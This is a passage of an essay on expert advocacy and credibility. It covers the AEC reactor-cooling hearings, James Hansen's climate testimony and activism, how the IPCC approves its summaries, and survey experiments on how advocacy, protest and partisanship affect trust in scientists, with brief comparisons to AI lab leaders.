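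The critics lacked credibility with the officials judging them, because they openly opposed the commission's policy and had never designed a reactor. But they had the right to see documents and cross-examine witnesses. Under questioning, engineers from the commission's own staff and laboratories admitted that they doubted the emergency systems, and some had said so in internal memos. Because these engineers were speaking against their employer's interest, their doubts were much harder to dismiss than Ford's. A series in *Science* then accused AEC managers of diverting safety money to another reactor programme and keeping safety researchers away from the regulatory staff.

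The sessions ran, with breaks, until July 1973. That December the commission tightened the rules, lowering the maximum fuel-cladding temperature allowed in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the change was far too small. Also in 1973, the AEC's new chairman, the biologist Dixy Lee Ray, increased funding for safety research and moved that research out of the division the critics had accused.

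In October 1974 Congress voted to break up the AEC, giving its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research to a separate energy agency. Ford and Kendall had helped draw attention to a long-standing complaint that one body should not both promote and regulate nuclear power, but there were many other causes. The official history on the NRC website has chapters on the cooling dispute, earthquakes, heated river water, radiation limits and the AEC's 1971 court defeat over environmental law. Nixon also wanted a single agency for energy research, and the oil embargo of late 1973 made that urgent, so Congress would probably have reorganized the AEC even without the hearings. The new regulator took over the AEC's safety staff and its 1973 cooling rules.

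## James Hansen, the IPCC and governments

Climate scientists have taken much the same warning to governments in two different ways. James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate laboratory in New York, told the US Senate in June 1988 that global warming had begun. Over the next 25 years he became a campaigner, and police arrested him several times at protests. Also in 1988, two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel assesses published research in reports that appear every six or seven years, and does no new research itself. Its rules bar it from campaigning or recommending policies. In Pielke's terms, Hansen became an issue advocate, while the panel is mostly a science arbiter and acts partly as an honest broker when it compares ways of cutting emissions.

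### Hansen's testimony in 1988

Hansen had testified about the greenhouse effect in 1987 and got little press coverage, according to *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. By June 1988 much of the country was in drought. Tim Wirth, the Democratic senator who organized that month's hearing, later said he had picked a time when Washington was usually very hot. Hansen made a bolder claim this time, but the weather probably had at least as much to do with the attention he got.

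*Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988) is the transcript of the hearing at which Hansen told senators that the Earth was warmer than at any time in about a century of measurements. He attributed the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence" and said this effect was already making hot summers more likely.

Hansen's famous 99% figure was his confidence that the warming trend was real, not his confidence about its cause. By 1987 the global temperature had risen almost 0.4°C above its 1950–1980 average, and he put the odds of a chance warming that large at about 1%. To identify the cause, he relied on the match between the observed warming and the warming in his computer model, and on details such as a cooling of the upper atmosphere while the ground warmed. He said these signs were "at best just beginning to emerge" and that nobody could blame a specific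 drought on the greenhouse effect.

Journalists reported a stronger claim. According to the story that the Associated Press (2018) republished for the hearing's thirtieth anniversary, there was only a 1% chance that Hansen was wrong about the cause of the warming. Twenty years after the hearing, Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* still described him as 99% certain that pollution was warming the Earth and causing droughts and heat waves. Hansen had encouraged this reading by telling reporters, as he left the room, that it was time to "stop waffling".

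Scientists had until then been cautious about naming a cause for the recent warmth, as Shabecoff (1988) noted in *Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells US Senate*. Many still were in June 1989, when Richard Kerr reported in *Science*, under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat", that many researchers expected the warming but thought Hansen had overstated the certainty that it had begun.

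Politicians responded to Hansen faster than his colleagues did. Within weeks, several members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". Hansen had made politicians talk about the subject without making them more willing to pay for action on it, and Congress did not pass a limit on emissions.

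### The budget office and the 1989 testimony

As a government employee, Hansen had to submit his testimony to the White House Office of Management and Budget for review. In the spring of 1989 the office added a first-person paragraph that made Hansen appear to call his own conclusions about drought unreliable. He asked the office to change the words "not reliable", and it refused. At a hearing on 8 May, Senator Al Gore asked Hansen why he was contradicting himself, and said he thought he knew the answer. Hansen replied that he had not written the paragraph, according to the transcript in *Climate Surprises* (1989). The office admitted the change, and all three television networks covered the story that day, according to All Our Yesterdays' *May 8, 1989* (2026).

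Hansen's manner does not explain the edit. His statement already noted that the opinions were his own and represented neither government policy nor a scientific consensus. When Gore praised him for telling the truth, he answered that "we have to be careful to distinguish between truth and opinion". The office objected to how confident he was, which is a matter of content, and the objection had some scientific support. Jerry Mahlman, a climate modeller at the same hearing, put the chance of worse droughts in the middle of continents at about two in three, while Hansen thought the chance was much higher. An editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games*, said that Hansen was claiming more certainty than the science allowed, but that the office was still wrong to put words in his mouth.

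The attempt to tone Hansen down gave him more influence than his testimony alone would have. Gore promised "the Congressional equivalent of World War III" if anyone punished him. That week, American delegates at an international conference had no official strategy to endorse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disputes Hinder Action on World Warming Trend*. Within days the White House announced that it would seek a climate treaty after all. The embarrassment probably hurried the decision, but other governments and some of Bush's officials were already pressing for a treaty. The 1992 treaty set no binding limits on emissions, largely because Bush would not accept them.

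### From government scientist to campaigner

In October 2004 Hansen criticized George W. Bush's administration in a speech in Iowa and said he would vote for John Kerry. In December 2005 NASA's press office refused to let National Public Radio interview him. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) found that the press office had refused partly because it feared he would discuss policy as well as science.

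Official records rarely show so directly that a scientist lost access because of advocacy. But the same investigation found that from late 2004 to early 2006 the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in general, including in news releases about other scientists' research. ProPublica reported in *NASA Report Confirms Science Distortion* that some NASA scientists said they had censored themselves. The subject therefore seems to have mattered more than who was speaking. The inspectors found no credible evidence that senior officials had ordered any of this, and found that NASA's scientists had kept publishing in journals as usual.

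This restriction backfired too. The *New York Times* reported it early in 2006, fourteen senators asked for the investigation, and NASA rewrote its media policy. *Politics of Climate Change On Display at Congressional Hearing* reports that George Deutsch, a press officer who had joined NASA at 23 after an internship on Bush's re-election campaign, told a House committee in March 2007 that he had never censored anybody. Hansen testified at the same hearing and attacked cuts to NASA's earth science budget, AIP reported.

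After that he campaigned openly. In June 2008 a House committee invited him back for the anniversary of his first famous testimony, at an event called *Global Warming Twenty Years Later* (2008). He argued that the heads of fossil fuel companies should stand trial for crimes against humanity and nature. He wanted a rising fee on carbon, with the revenue divided equally among the public, and he opposed the emissions-trading bill that Democratic leaders tried to pass in 2009. Police arrested him that June at a protest against a coal mine in West Virginia, and again at the White House in 2010, 2011 and 2013. He retired from NASA in April 2013 to spend more time on campaigning and lawsuits against the government.

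NASA kept Hansen as director of the laboratory until he retired, despite his arrests. By then, mostly Democrats welcomed him in Congress, but Democrats had also organized the 1988 and 1989 hearings. Neither his preferred policy nor the bill he opposed became law. In 2015 President Obama rejected the Keystone XL oil pipeline, the target of the 2011 and 2013 protests, but police had arrested more than a thousand other people over it, so Hansen's share of the credit can't be determined.

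### How the 1988 projections held up

An adviser who turns out to be right should gain credibility, and Hansen gave Congress projections that people could check. He presented three scenarios. Scenario A assumed that emissions continued on their existing path, Scenario C assumed drastic cuts that stopped the growth of greenhouse gases by 2000, and Scenario B lay in between.

In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared old climate projections with what had happened since. One of the four, Gavin Schmidt, had succeeded Hansen as head of the NASA laboratory, but the comparison used public data and covered 17 projections. Hansen's Scenario B, the closest to the actual course of emissions, had overestimated the warming by about half. Most of the error came from gases other than carbon dioxide, such as methane and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that governments later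 phased out. Once the researchers allowed for this, Hansen's model agreed reasonably well with the observed warming. The model was also somewhat too sensitive, warming by 4.2°C when carbon dioxide doubled, compared with the IPCC's 2021 best estimate of 3°C.

Hansen's regional forecast did worse. The model tended to show extra warming in the Midwest and Southeast in the late 1980s and 1990s, though he warned that it was an imperfect tool for regional forecasts. Summers in much of that area have since warmed less than in the rest of the country.

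Hansen was therefore right about the direction of global warming and roughly right about its size, but his record persuaded mainly people who already agreed with him. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called his warning "prescient" in *Ranking Member Johnson Statement on the 30th Anniversary*. In 1998 Patrick Michaels, a climatologist who doubted that warming would be serious, showed another House committee only Scenario A, the highest of Hansen's three scenarios, and said the forecast had failed badly. The two parties heard different accounts of the same forecast, so Hansen never had the agreed track record that Calvert's model requires.

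### How governments approve an IPCC summary

The panel's members are governments, which approve the outline of each report before scientists write it. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and the ways to limit it. Experts review the first draft, then experts and governments review the second. The first draft of the 2007 report on impacts received 22,205 comments, according to *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the panel's procedures by the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies.

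A team of scientists then drafts a short Summary for Policymakers, the part that officials are most likely to read. Government representatives meet for several days to approve it line by line. The scientists who lead the report can reject a change that contradicts the full text. These meetings often end with an all-night session, so large delegations, or those with unusual stamina, can have more influence. People often compare the newer International AI Safety Report with the IPCC's assessments, but governments do not approve it line by line.

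The panel describes its work as "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive". Its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, for example, found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to keep warming to that level, but it did not tell governments to aim for 1.5°C. Governments had asked for the report when they adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015. The governments that will use a report also decide what it covers, so the panel's scientists do not draw up the list of options alone. This partly answers the objection that drawing up such a list is already a political act.

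Critics of line-by-line approval think it produces summaries that are too cautious, since delegates can hold out against any sentence that embarrasses their government. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who led a chapter of the 2014 report, wrote in an open letter that governments had cut nearly three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation. Respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire raised more concerns about the approval stage than about any other.

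Defenders reply that a government finds it hard to dismiss a text that its own delegates approved. The InterAcademy Council added that governments with opposite aims may cancel out each other's influence. Approval does not always make a summary milder either. A Dutch government agency found that the 2007 summary on impacts emphasized the harm from climate change more than the full report did, and governments had approved that emphasis.

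Sometimes the cautious government was right. A chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate, and the error was a large one. One expert reviewer had pointed to research on growing glaciers in the region, but the claim stayed in the chapter. India's government objected to the same conclusion in the draft summary, calling it "very drastic" and asking for a reference. The final summary omitted it, so the error remained only in the chapter, which governments did not edit line by line.

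Approving an IPCC summary commits governments to less than defenders of the approval process hope. They all accepted the summary of the 1.5°C report in October 2018, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference in Poland "welcome" the report.

### The replacement of Robert Watson

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist, became chair of the panel in 1996. He was chief scientist at the World Bank and had worked in the Clinton administration. According to Grist, the panel began to call more openly for climate policy under him. On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush took office, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol faxed the White House a memo that asked, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The memo also complained of "Clinton/Gore carry-overs with aggressive agendas" (Climate Files, *2001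 ExxonMobil's Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*) and accused Watson of leaking drafts to serve his "personal agenda" (Revkin 2002, *Dispute Arises Over a Push to Change Climate Panel*).

White House officials told Revkin that the memo had not influenced their decisions. ExxonMobil told the BBC that none of its employees had written it and that the company had only passed it on (*Climate scientist ousted*, 2002). On 2 April 2002 the State Department backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, and on 19 April governments elected him by 76 votes to 49.

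In Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002), delegates described the American motives for supporting Pachauri. Doing so helped relations with India and looked generous to developing countries. Most important, they thought, the panel would have less influence in American politics without an American chair. That last motive concerns the messenger, but it has more to do with Watson's nationality and standing in Washington than with his tone.

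Pachauri would have been an odd choice if the administration had mainly wanted a chair who kept out of policy. He had advised Gore on a book about the environment, and he told Physics Today that the world needed to go "far beyond" the emission cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that Bush had rejected. Watson's years with Clinton and the quarrel over Kyoto explain the American vote better than his outspokenness does. Many developing countries had their own reasons to vote for an Indian, including their wish for a bigger role in the panel.

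The panel's conclusion about warming grew stronger under Pachauri, its new chair. In 2001 the panel had judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming, meaning a probability above 66%. The 2007 report raised this to "very likely", or above 90%. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences also assessed the panel's work in 2001, at the request of Bush's White House, and endorsed its findings, but Bush still refused to join Kyoto.

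### The 2010 review and advocacy by the panel's leaders

Pachauri, who replaced an outspoken chair, was also criticized for being outspoken. In late 2009 he called an Indian government paper "voodoo science" after it questioned whether warming was shrinking the Himalayan glaciers. The 2035 error became international news soon afterwards. The panel took more than a month to issue a statement, and did not say in it whether there had been an error. In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council for its review.

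The council found that the panel's spokespeople had not always kept to its mandate, and warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". It advised leaders not to give personal opinions when discussing the reports, because listeners would mistake them for the panel's official position. The Pembina Institute, a Canadian environmental group, called this sound advice in *External review affirms quality of UN-backed climate research, suggests changes*, but thought anyone who understood how serious the problem was would find it very hard to follow.

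The council had read questionnaires and interviewed scientists and officials, but it had not measured whether advocacy reduced anybody's trust. Survey experiments have since tested whether advocacy by climate scientists reduces public trust, with mixed results. The council also said that poor communications had put the panel's reputation at risk. Pachauri's outspokenness, the glacier error and the slow reply all came within a few months, so nobody can say how much harm each did.

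### Whether the broker did better

Judged by treaties, the IPCC did far better than Hansen. Its first report, in 1990, contributed to the 1992 climate treaty, its second to the Kyoto Protocol, and its fifth to the Paris agreement. Hansen's testimony led to bills that failed, and it probably sped up the White House's change of mind about a treaty in 1989.

The comparison is unfairly favourable to the panel, though, because governments set it up to inform negotiations that many of them already wanted. They were more likely from the start to use advice they had asked for. The historian Spencer Weart has argued that the Reagan administration favoured an intergovernmental panel partly because it distrusted scientists who spoke for themselves. Hansen and the panel also did different jobs. He made voters and legislators notice the problem, while the panel gave diplomats a text they could all cite,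 much as Kennedy's advisers had given officials a version of Rachel Carson's warning that they could accept.

The panel kept its rule against recommending policies, but this neutrality did not protect it in the United States once climate policy had become a partisan issue. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American officials from attending a panel meeting in China. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the panel, the 1992 climate treaty and dozens of other international bodies.

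Most other governments have stayed, including large oil exporters, but they now disagree over the timetable. Many rich countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three parts of the next assessment by 2028, in time for a UN review of progress under the Paris agreement. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that scientists and reviewers need more time. Opponents of the faster schedule say their own would avoid "politicising" climate science, as Bomzan (2026) reports in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. They are using the panel's ideal of neutrality to delay its reports. One option would hold back the part on cutting emissions until July 2029.

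In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a schedule for the IPCC's reports, and they also failed to agree on a budget, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In an open letter, scientists working on the reports warned about funding and delays (Berwyn's *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (2026)). On 4 December governments agreed on the 2027 budget and put off talks on the schedule until March. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the group on physical science, called the panel's optimistic press release "misleading", because its work would continue only under very difficult conditions (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)).

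After ordering the withdrawal, Trump still cited the panel for support, claiming in November 2026 that it had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" climate projections. Crosscheck's *Did the UN IPCC Withdraw or Debunk Climate Science?* (2026) traced the claim to independent researchers who had updated the scenarios used in climate projections, and found that the panel had not abandoned its science. Trump would have had little reason to claim the panel's support if he thought his audience gave its word no weight.

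## Experiments on scientists who take political positions

Since the InterAcademy Council warned the IPCC's leaders against advocacy in 2010, researchers have run a series of survey experiments on how taking a position affects a scientist's credibility. Typically they write several versions of a short text about or by a scientist, randomly assign each participant one version to read, and ask how credible the scientist seems. If the groups are large, a clear gap between their ratings must come from the difference between the versions. Most of the scientists are fictional, and most of the participants are American adults on an online survey panel.

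Readers have generally tolerated scientists who recommend a policy. They have been much harder on scientists who side with the other political party.

Researchers who study policy advocacy mostly measure credibility by having participants rate the scientist on nine traits: three for competence (such as "expert"), three for integrity (such as "honest") and three for goodwill (such as "cares about society"). The credibility score is the average of these ratings, so it can hide cases where an advocate gains on goodwill but loses on competence.

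### Recommending a policy

John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University published the most commonly cited of these experiments in 2017. In 2014, they showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. They made him a meteorologist because people generally trust weather forecasters, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

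The post came in six versions. In the mildest, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of a range of policies, called for action without naming any, or asked for limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants. None of these noticeably changed his credibility, so readers trusted a science arbiter, an honest broker and an issue advocate about equally. His credibility fell slightly when he called for more nuclear power plants. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that no version reduced trust in other scientists.

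Kotcher's team concluded that the policy matters more than the act of advocating it. Readers may have marked Wilson down because they disliked his proposal, as Hovland and Weiss's students marked down articles they disagreed with. That would be a reaction to the content, not a messenger effect. Conservatives rated Wilson lower than other readers did in every version, including those without advocacy, so his recommendations cannot explain that gap.

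The test was mild because participants saw only a post advertising an interview, not the interview itself, and rated all six statements as more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man who fit the stereotype of a scientist, and readers might have given a woman or a non-white scientist less freedom. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the result in a commentary but warned colleagues not to take it as "a green light" to say anything they liked, according to the publisher's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

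Members of the same group then studied what makes a recommendation damage a scientist's credibility. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 American adults an extract from a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He either described only the dangers, or also made a mild proposal or one that a separate group of readers had rated as more controversial. For flu, the mild proposal was to require signs about hand-washing in restaurants and public buildings by law, and the controversial one was to require every American by law to have a flu shot each year.

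According to the corrected figures in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), Wilson's score on an eight-point scale fell by 0.38 points when he proposed compulsory flu shots. This was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary between people. But his score rose by 0.26 when he proposed restricting coastal development, his controversial proposal on severe weather. The controversial proposals on marijuana and climate change made no reliable difference. Mild proposals raised his score by 0.28 for severe weather and 0.30 for climate change, and never reliably lowered it. Readers' political ideology explained little of this variation.

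The researchers suspected that advocating mandatory flu shots did more damage because a vaccine mandate applies to everybody, while few people own land on the coast. By that reasoning, a law that binds only a handful of AI developers should do its advocate little harm with the public. It might do more harm with officials, who would have to pass the law and defend it.

Beall and colleagues also asked why readers thought Wilson had written the article. Readers found him more credible if they believed he wanted to serve the public or was following the evidence, and less credible if they believed he was promoting himself. The flu mandate made readers more likely to think politics had motivated him, but that belief did not predict lower credibility once the researchers controlled for the other motives. Readers who thought he wanted to persuade them did not find him less credible, and on flu and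 climate change they rated him slightly higher. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the beliefs may be a result of trusting Wilson rather than a cause.

An experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney (2012) helps explain why persuasion sometimes does not reduce trust. They led some participants to expect climate scientists to inform and others to expect them to persuade. Participants trusted a message more when its aim matched what they expected. Officials who expect a chief executive to lobby may therefore object less to that lobbying than to a policy pitch in a technical briefing.

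These experiments usually varied the policy and the act of recommending it together. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* (Agley, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) came closest to separating the two. In September 2022, the team showed 1,526 American adults a social media post about a real study of face masks and COVID-19. Half saw only the findings, and half also saw the study's recommendation that everyone should start wearing masks immediately. The team predicted that the recommendation would reduce trust and registered this prediction in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing their hypothesis after seeing the data.

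Adding the mask recommendation to the post did not lower trust on any of the five measures, which covered trust in science generally as well as in this scientist and this research. On one measure, willingness to trust information from the post's author, the recommendation made liberals a little more trusting and conservatives a little less. That difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and with five measures, one such result could easily be chance. Nearly every American also had a settled opinion about masks by September 2022, so one more sentence about them may have had little effect.

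The Dutch experiment on paved gardens produced the most favourable result for advocacy. Van Sebille and colleagues surveyed 996 adults in January 2025, and the issue advocate scored slightly higher than the science arbiter on the usual nine traits. All versions averaged between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7, and the difference was reliable only when the researchers combined the groups shown a chart with those shown a photograph. The advocate's largest lead was in sensitivity, and readers rated the two equally expert, competent and trustworthy.

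Hardly anyone objects to greener gardens, though, and both versions carried the same headline in favour of removing tiles, so the arbiter's text was not entirely neutral. Even so, readers who worried little about climate change tended to trust the advocate slightly less than the arbiter, while those who worried a lot tended to trust him slightly more. The advocate's readers felt no more inclined than the arbiter's to change their own gardens.

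When asked directly, people often say they want scientists to advocate. Van Sebille's team cites a 2021 survey led by Cologna in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate for specific climate policies. Respondents thought an advocate would be less objective but no less honest, and more likely to act in society's interest. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) found that 54% of people worldwide supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it.

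Americans are split by party on whether scientists should take an active part in policy debates. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 51% of Americans thought they should, including 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans. Americans who trust science are much more likely to want scientists in public life, though this link is weaker or reversed in some other countries. Support for advocacy in the abstract may therefore come largely from people who already trust the advocates.

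### Protest and hypocrisy

Some scientists, like James Hansen, go beyond recommending a policy and join protests. The Psychologist described an experiment in which 303 psychology students in New York read an article about dangerous heatwaves, supposedly by an environmental scientist. In one version, police had arrested the scientist for civil disobedience against fossil fuel companies. In another he raised money for climate causes, and in a third he limited himself to advocacy. The arrest made students worry more about climate change and did not reduce the scientist's credibility, but the students leaned left and mostly supported environmental action.

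Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, used a more varied sample of 2,856 American adults. Participants read a newspaper article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. Depending on the version, the article mentioned no scientist, said that a Dr Alex Fraser supported the protest, or said that Fraser took part in it. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted Fraser, and environmental scientists in general, as sources of information about climate change.

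Trust in environmental scientists was the same whichever article participants had read. The data were about 38 times as likely if Fraser's involvement made no difference to that trust as if it did. There was weak evidence that participants trusted Fraser himself slightly more when he joined the protest. Republicans trusted him much less than Democrats did, and there was moderate evidence that his joining did not widen this gap. His involvement did not increase support for the protesters' cause.

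Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist scientist with one who stays out of activism, which the other two experiments did not do, and their results were less reassuring. In their first study, 491 Americans each read two profiles, one of a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and one of a scientist who gave public lectures and interviews. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 out of 7) and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both scientists about equally. The activist also admitted seeing no strong divide between research and politics, while the other scientist claimed to be neutral, so the profiles differed in more than activism.

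The second study, which was preregistered, compared a scientist arrested for blocking trains with one who taught and organized lectures. The 636 participants rated the arrested scientist's expertise at 5.42 out of 7, against 6.24 for the other scientist, and the credibility of the findings at 6.71 out of 10, against 8.15. Both gaps are more than half a standard deviation. Trust in the scientist's field was also lower, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The penalty was larger among people on the right, though nearly everyone except the most left-wing participants found the arrested scientist's findings less credible. Participants who did not call themselves activists rated those findings 1.8 points lower, and those who did rated them 0.8 points lower.

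The two sets of results are compatible. Thürmer's team took its description of the arrested scientist from the New York experiment, where students gave a similar credibility rating of 6.11. Only the uninvolved scientist, whom the students did not read about, scored much higher, and even the arrested scientist's rating was fairly good. Scientists may therefore lose credibility by becoming activists at all, and lose little more by choosing a more disruptive protest. Participants in Thürmer's studies read both profiles one after the other, which probably sharpened the contrast.

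Activists also looked more hypocritical, which matters because advisers lose a good deal of credibility and influence when their conduct contradicts their advice. Van Sebille and colleagues report that in a 2016 study by Attari, Krantz and Weber, climate researchers lost much of their credibility when participants learned that they had large carbon footprints, and participants became less willing to cut their own energy use. A 2019 follow-up found that support for the policies the researchers advocated also fell.

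An AI lab that warns about powerful models while building them invites the same complaint. The comparison is imperfect, because labs such as Anthropic argue that if someone is going to build at the frontier, it should be careful developers, whereas climate scientists don't claim that their flights help the climate. But this argument only helps labs with officials who have heard it and accept it.

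### Taking a party's side

A scientist can recommend a carbon tax without supporting a party, though readers may still infer that they support one. Americans' trust in scientists already differs by party. According to *Rebuilding GeoHealth*, the Pew Research Center found in January 2026 that 89% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were confident that scientists act in the public interest.

In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how openly taking a political side affects trust in a scientific institution. The journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In a preregistered experiment in the summer of 2021, Zhang told half of 4,260 American adults about the endorsement and summarized its criticisms of Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. He told the other half about the journal's new visual design. He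 then asked participants how well informed and how unbiased they thought *Nature* was.

Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 of a standard deviation lower on being informed and 0.63 lower on being unbiased. Before the message, the gap between Trump and Biden supporters on being informed was only 0.39. Biden supporters' ratings rose by only 0.11 on being informed and did not reliably change on bias. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16. There was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

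Zhang also measured something closer to behaviour. He offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, at a time when the Delta variant was spreading quickly. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had not heard about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s articles, and the share was 14.2 percentage points lower among those who had heard about it. Both groups were offered the same articles, so this is a messenger effect, and it affected a subject on which the readers' own health was at stake.

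Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. Zhang concluded that readers were learning something about the journal and not just reacting to the mention of politics. An official in Calvert's model might similarly use a partisan connection to guess what kind of adviser is speaking. The result also suggests that a lab has less to lose with officials who already believe it favours the other party. The size of the effect is uncertain because the message repeated *Nature*'s criticism of Trump, and some of his supporters may have been reacting to that.

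In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) looked at the Twitter posts of about 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users. They then showed a representative sample of 1,700 Americans made-up profiles of academics, with political posts modelled on real tweets. Respondents rated each academic's credibility and their own willingness to read that academic's opinions. Neutral scientists scored highest on both.

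| Scientist's political posts | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read compared with a neutral scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

The penalty depended on the respondent's party. Democratic respondents rated Democratic-leaning scientists about as highly as neutral ones and rated Republican-leaning ones lower. Republican respondents liked moderately Republican scientists best. They lost confidence in Democratic-leaning scientists, but also lost some in the most conservative ones. This helps explain why strongly Republican scientists were penalized most overall, since both parties marked them down. Alabrese and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,000 more Americans and got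 the same results. A scientist's politics mattered more to respondents than seniority or the university's rank, and gender and field made no significant difference.

A further experiment separated the effect of discussing political subjects from the effect of showing political sympathies. It described economists with the same expertise, but varied whether they tweeted about research on a politically charged topic and whether they signalled a party. Tweeting about charged research that conflicted with Republicans' views was enough to lower an economist's credibility among them, and a left-leaning signal lowered it further. Democrats trusted economists more when the research matched their views and much less when the economist seemed to lean right.

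An expert may acquire a political label without supporting a party. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* tested whether a scientist who merely describes the risks of climate change seems more liberal, and whether one who describes the risks of marijuana seems more conservative. Dablander's team, reviewing such research, reports that describing risks can affect a scientist's credibility for marijuana but not for climate change, and that the effect depends on the listener's party. Not every topic brings a political label, but a neutral topic could start to if the parties come to disagree about it.

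Scientists seem to know about the penalty but to overestimate it. When Alabrese's team asked 128 scientists from several countries to predict the results, the scientists expected larger losses than respondents had imposed. Many said they hesitated to share political views online. As a group, they thought it more acceptable to speak within their expertise and expected a small benefit from doing so.

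The same division appeared outside a survey experiment in 2017, around the March for Science, a series of rallies across the United States. Shortly before the rallies, one of Kotcher's co-authors warned in The Conversation that conservatives might dismiss the marchers if they saw the rallies as a protest against Trump. A survey conducted just before and just after the rallies found that liberals came to think better of scientists and conservatives thought worse of them. People were not randomly assigned to hear about the marches, so other news in those weeks may have contributed to the change.

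### How well the results apply to officials

Participants in these experiments read one or two short texts and answered questions minutes later, so their answers are weak evidence of how years of dealing with the same lab leader would affect an official's trust. They also saw no reply from opponents, whereas real advocates face rivals who call them alarmists, as Patrick Michaels did to Hansen over his forecasts.

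Dr Wilson and Dr Fraser were fictional, so a single post or protest was a large share of what participants knew about them. The effects are therefore probably larger than they would be for a well-known person. But trust fell most for *Nature*, which is real and famous, even though Zhang reminded every participant that it was one of the most prestigious journals in the world.

Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists from several countries, who are the nearest comparison to government officials because they assess sources for a living. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. For Democratic scientists the gaps were 5% and 2%, too small to be reliable. Many of the journalists were liberal, and the conservatives among them showed a comparable bias against Democratic scientists.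 The journalists were no less partisan in this test than other readers, although the sample was small.

Most of the results are also statements about trust, and participants had nothing at stake when they made them. The article requests in Zhang's study and the newsletter sign-ups in Alabrese's experiment with economists are better evidence, because participants had to make a choice. But a minister deciding whether to restrict a model has far more at stake. She might take a warning seriously from someone she would rate as biased in a survey, or she might distrust it more, since she could lose her job for acting on it.

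The biggest difference between these scientists and lab leaders is that none of the scientists was selling the thing they warned about. Dr Wilson had no shares in a nuclear company, and few people would profit from greener gardens. Beall's team cites research by Critchley in which people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, whom they suspected of seeking personal gain. In Beall's data, suspicion of self-promotion lowered credibility on all four topics. A lab leader faces that suspicion before recommending anything. Readers tolerated scientists who advocated policies, but they may not tolerate an advocate whose company would be subject to the policy or might benefit from it.

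### Warnings about AI

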